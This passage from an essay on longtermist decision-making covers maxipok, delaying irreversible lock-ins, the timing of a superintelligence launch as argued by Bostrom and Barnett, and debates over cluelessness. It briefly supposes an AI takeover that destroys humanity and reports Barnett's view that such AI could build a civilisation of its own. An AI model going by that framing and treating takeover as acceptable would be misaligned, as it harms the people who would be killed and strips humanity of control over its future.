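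Preventing lasting misery has broader support. Nearly every ranking considered earlier places permanent misery below extinction, mediocre rule and flourishing, so moving probability from misery to any of these is an improvement. The only exception is a ranking with a neutral range so wide that it covers even terrible lives.

Under maxipok, making a catastrophe less bad counts for nothing. Suppose permanent misery has a 2 per cent chance and would be worth −8 a year. Halving its severity would add 0.08 a year in expectation, as much as moving 0.8 percentage points of probability from extinction to a flourishing future worth 10 a year. The formula above omits this benefit because it counts every catastrophe as zero.

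The case for work that prevents misery can disappear if that work also makes good outcomes less likely. A measure might lower the chances of permanent misery and of flourishing by 1 percentage point each and raise the chance of extinction by 2 points. At face value, it gains 0.08 and loses 0.10, so it makes things worse. If suffering counts four times as heavily as happiness, the gain rises to 0.32 and the loss stays at 0.10, so the measure makes things better. Someone who accepts both weightings should treat the measure as unranked against doing nothing.

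### Better lock-ins and reversible choices

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends postponing irreversible decisions and improving the ones that people do make. Its suggestions include spreading power among the institutions that govern advanced AI, encouraging moral reflection before anything becomes permanent, and keeping ideologues and would-be dictators from designing those institutions.

Improvements that need less moral agreement have more support. In the earlier example, benevolent AI rule was worth 9 or 5 a year and turbulent self-government 6 or 8, depending on how we weigh comfort against self-government, so the test supports neither. But if AI rule is coming anyway, a right to leave its territory might raise its value to 9.2 on the first weighting and 6 on the second, in which case the test would support that reform. Such reforms get less attention than the choice of regime, although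 people with opposed ideals can work on them together.

Keeping the choice of regime open might avoid the need for agreement. Suppose that one of the two weightings is correct and that a period of reflection would reveal which. Let p be the chance that the correct weighting is the one favouring comfort.

| Choice | Expected value per year |
|---|---|
| Lock in AI rule now | 9p + 5(1 − p) |
| Lock in self-government now | 6p + 8(1 − p) |
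| Wait, then choose | 9p + 8(1 − p) |

Waiting is better than AI rule by 3(1 − p) and better than self-government by 3p in every year after the choice. Unless we are already certain which weighting is correct, the overtaking rule therefore favors waiting despite any finite loss it causes.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar case about infinite ethics as a whole. He argues that we understand too little about whether our actions can have endless effects, or how to value such effects, so we should first aim for a wiser and more capable civilisation that could act on a better understanding. Its members still could not write down a complete ranking that respects Pareto and finite anonymity. But they might find a good reason to give up one of those principles, or learn enough physics to show that the problem never arises.

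Waiting can itself lock in an outcome, which weakens the case for it. A ruler who secures ten years in power might use them to gain another twenty, and acquire advanced AI in that time. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever claims them first, while everyone else is still reflecting, could keep them permanently.

Let r be the chance that waiting ends in permanent mediocre rule, worth 2 a year. If acceptable values of p run from 0.2 to 0.8, waiting beats both alternatives at every one of those values only if r is below about 9 per cent. It is hard to be confident that r is that low for a long delay in which rival states are building powerful AI. It seems easier for modest measures, such as a temporary ban on claiming territory beyond Earth, or treaties that cover space or the rights of digital minds and expire unless governments renew them.

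Waiting also helps only if there is something to learn and the people in charge will act on it. If both weightings are acceptable and neither is uniquely correct, reflection will not show which future is better. Nor will it rank two streams when the better one alternates in blocks of doubling length.

### When to launch superintelligence

The most heated argument about waiting concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares its launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching at once then raises life expectancy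 if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent. These figures show when a launch would lengthen the average life, not what risk anyone should accept. Many people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying now, and the models in which extra years matter less and less recommend more caution.

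A launch can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a constant rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. It follows that another year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than roughly

m₀(1 − x) − m₁.

With the lifespans above and a current risk of 20 per cent, the threshold is about 1.9 percentage points, because about one person in forty dies during the year and loses the chance of a much longer life. Delays are longest when safety research moves at a moderate rate, since very slow research never reaches the threshold and very fast research soon leaves little risk to remove.

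Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the finished system to study. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause should depend on safety test results. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

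In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left the long-run analysis for another time. If we count all future people, and assume their lives would be good, deaths while we wait for superintelligence are a finite loss, and civilisation's survival matters most. A year's wait then only has to cut the AI risk by more than the risk that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. If that other risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the required cut falls from 1.9 percentage points to 0.08.

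| Cut in AI risk from one more year | Counting people alive today | Counting all future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | Launch | Launch |
| 1 point | Launch | Wait |
| 3 points | Wait | Wait |

For someone who finds both ways of counting acceptable, the test supports waiting a year if that adds three points of safety. If it adds one point, the test permits both waiting and launching but supports neither.

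In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) rejects the right-hand column. AI systems that destroyed humanity could still build a civilisation of their own. On this view, a takeover would replace one civilisation with another, and we should weigh the loss of the eight billion people alive now against the lives that faster medical progress could save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point.

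The arithmetic supports both judgements if we count only deaths. A ten-percentage-point risk of killing all eight billion people is equivalent to 800 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people die each year from all causes, based on the 170,000 a day that Bostrom cites. A one-point risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, while some 620 million people die in a decade. Barnett puts the lives lost to a ten-year delay at nearly a billion, which looks high, but using 620 million instead leads to the same conclusion.

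Replacing humanity with AI would remove the long-run stakes only if an AI civilisation would be worth exactly as much on average as a human one. Under the overtaking rule, any lasting difference between them would outweigh eight billion lives. The earlier estimates of what a takeover might lead to ranged from permanent misery to flourishing or better, so the two civilisations look unranked, and calling them equal needs a separate argument. Barnett also argues, and this is harder to answer, that anyone who wants a delay for the sake of the far future must show that it would have a permanent and predictable effect, and not merely postpone a handover to AI that will happen anyway.

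Barnett and Bostrom also disagree about how technology becomes safe. Barnett argues that planes, cars and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that a pause mostly interrupts this process. In Bostrom's model, safety improves fastest before full deployment. Aviation seems a poor guide to the worst risks, because engineers could study each crash and build a better plane, but nobody would be left to study an extinction. It is a better guide to ordinary failures, which are the kind that current systems produce.

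People's own interests don't settle when to launch AI either. Bostrom argues that older people should generally want an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. But Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65 and calls accelerating it abhorrent in present circumstances.

A short delay can be worthwhile for a much smaller gain in safety. Suppose an AI company puts off training its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment. If this delayed superintelligence by six weeks too, the work would have to cut AI risk by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. If other research carried on and superintelligence arrived only two or three days later, the threshold would fall to less than 0.02 points. In that case, the test supports putting off the training if, on every acceptable estimate, the extra work cuts the risk by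 at least that much and the delay does not let a less careful rival take the lead.

### If almost nothing comes out ahead

All these verdicts depend on how wide a range of estimates we accept, and some philosophers think the range should be very wide. Greaves describes cases of complex cluelessness, in which we have specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, a research programme meant to cut the risk of extinction from AI by 1 percentage point might also draw talent and money into AI, speed up development or reassure regulators too soon. If acceptable estimates of its total effect run from a cut of 1 point to a rise of 0.2 points, the programme is better than doing nothing on some estimates and worse on others. That would still be true if it also brought a certain benefit of 0.1 points.

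DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, concludes from such cases that, as far as we can tell, no action is better than any other on impartial grounds. To prefer one action to another for impartial reasons, we would need grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences everywhere, would find it better. DiGiovanni argues that our picture of the consequences is too coarse to give us such grounds, partly because some of the most important possibilities have never occurred to us.

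A common reply is that we can ignore unforeseen effects because we have no idea whether they will be good or bad, so they cancel out. This works for the chaotic effects discussed earlier, where every possible benefit has an equally likely matching harm. DiGiovanni argues that it fails for possibilities we haven't thought of, because each new one we discover should change what we expect of the rest, and there is no reason for those changes to balance exactly.

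Other critics, including Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman, defend precise probabilities by arguing that people who use them make better decisions. DiGiovanni objects that to judge this, they must already assume either that better decisions maximise precise expected value or that we have a precise distribution over the problems people face. Lewis also argues that our guesses about long-run effects are probably a little better than chance, as forecasters' guesses on hard political questions are. The forecasters' record is evidence for this, but it covers questions whose answers soon became known, and nobody has a record of predicting what follows superintelligence.

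The argument may also prove too much. We can't foresee all the consequences of ordinary decisions either, and we don't conclude that all of them are arbitrary. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in details. In everyday life, we understand the mechanisms and have a history of success, whereas people trying to improve the very long run keep discovering reasons why a plan that looked good is bad. This distinction is reasonable, though it is hard to say which category a treaty on AI testing belongs in.

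The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a contest held in August 2026, collected newer replies to the problem. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report the winners and the three judges' comments in *Results*. Thornley won first prize for an argument that accepts imprecise probabilities. It holds that if an action is not best on any acceptable estimate, some lottery over the other actions beats it on every acceptable estimate, just as a lottery over AI rule and self-government beat shared rule. Some impartial preferences are therefore justified after all, and we can rule out the actions that are never best. One judge, Jesse Clifton, admired the argument but thought that being best on a single estimate is very weak support. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one estimate and terrible on another that recommends leaving to campaign for a pause.

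Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects to treating two actions as incomparable because of one outlying estimate. He proposes that one action can be better than another to a degree. In his example measure, we take the range of expected values for each action, subtract one midpoint from the other and divide by the sum of the half-widths. The research programme's benefit runs from −0.2 to 1, so its midpoint is 0.4 and its half-width is 0.6. Doing nothing has a benefit of 0, so the programme is better than doing nothing to degree 0.67, even though it is harmful on some estimates.

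That result is attractive, but Clifton points out that the measure violates independence, the principle that consequences common to both actions should not affect how the actions compare. The next example has three acceptable estimates and adds a background that is the same whichever action we choose.

| | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
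| Action B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| A with background | 4 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| B with background | 1 | −9 | 11 | 1 |

The measure ranks A above B without the background but B above A with it, although the background is irrelevant to the choice. This is a serious flaw in a rule meant to compare whole futures. If we instead use the midpoint of the differences between A and B, which run from −1 to 3, the background cancels out and A still ranks higher. Clifton notes that this version can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

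The other second-prize essay defends bracketing, which sets aside the consequences that we are clueless about and decides based on the rest. In its version, we ask whether an action is better or worse for each person, and ignore the people for whom we can't tell. Barnett argues for accelerating AI in much the same way. Bracketing may not avoid the problem, though it is a natural way to think. DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, thinks that even a donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, which leaves us clueless about the balance.

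The judges reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and nobody won the separate prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding answer. The objection therefore still stands against anyone who requires a priority to win on every estimate that nobody can rule out, a standard almost no priority could meet. A more workable approach is to state how far the estimates would have to move before a verdict changed, as with the value of 1.8 for K or the 9 per cent risk in waiting. Critics can then say which side of the threshold their own estimates fall on and why. If they reply that the evidence favours neither side, the priority is permitted but not supported.

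Even then, other reasons for acting remain. DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to impartial concern for all consequences and to similarly far-reaching values. It doesn't affect the duty not to deceive people or the compassion that moves us to protect those we can see are in danger. Many people could justify trying to prevent an AI catastrophe on these grounds, without any view about the next billion years. Others may work on AI risk because nobody has offered them a better option, and DiGiovanni thinks that people who admit this to themselves will be more open to changing course if one comes along.
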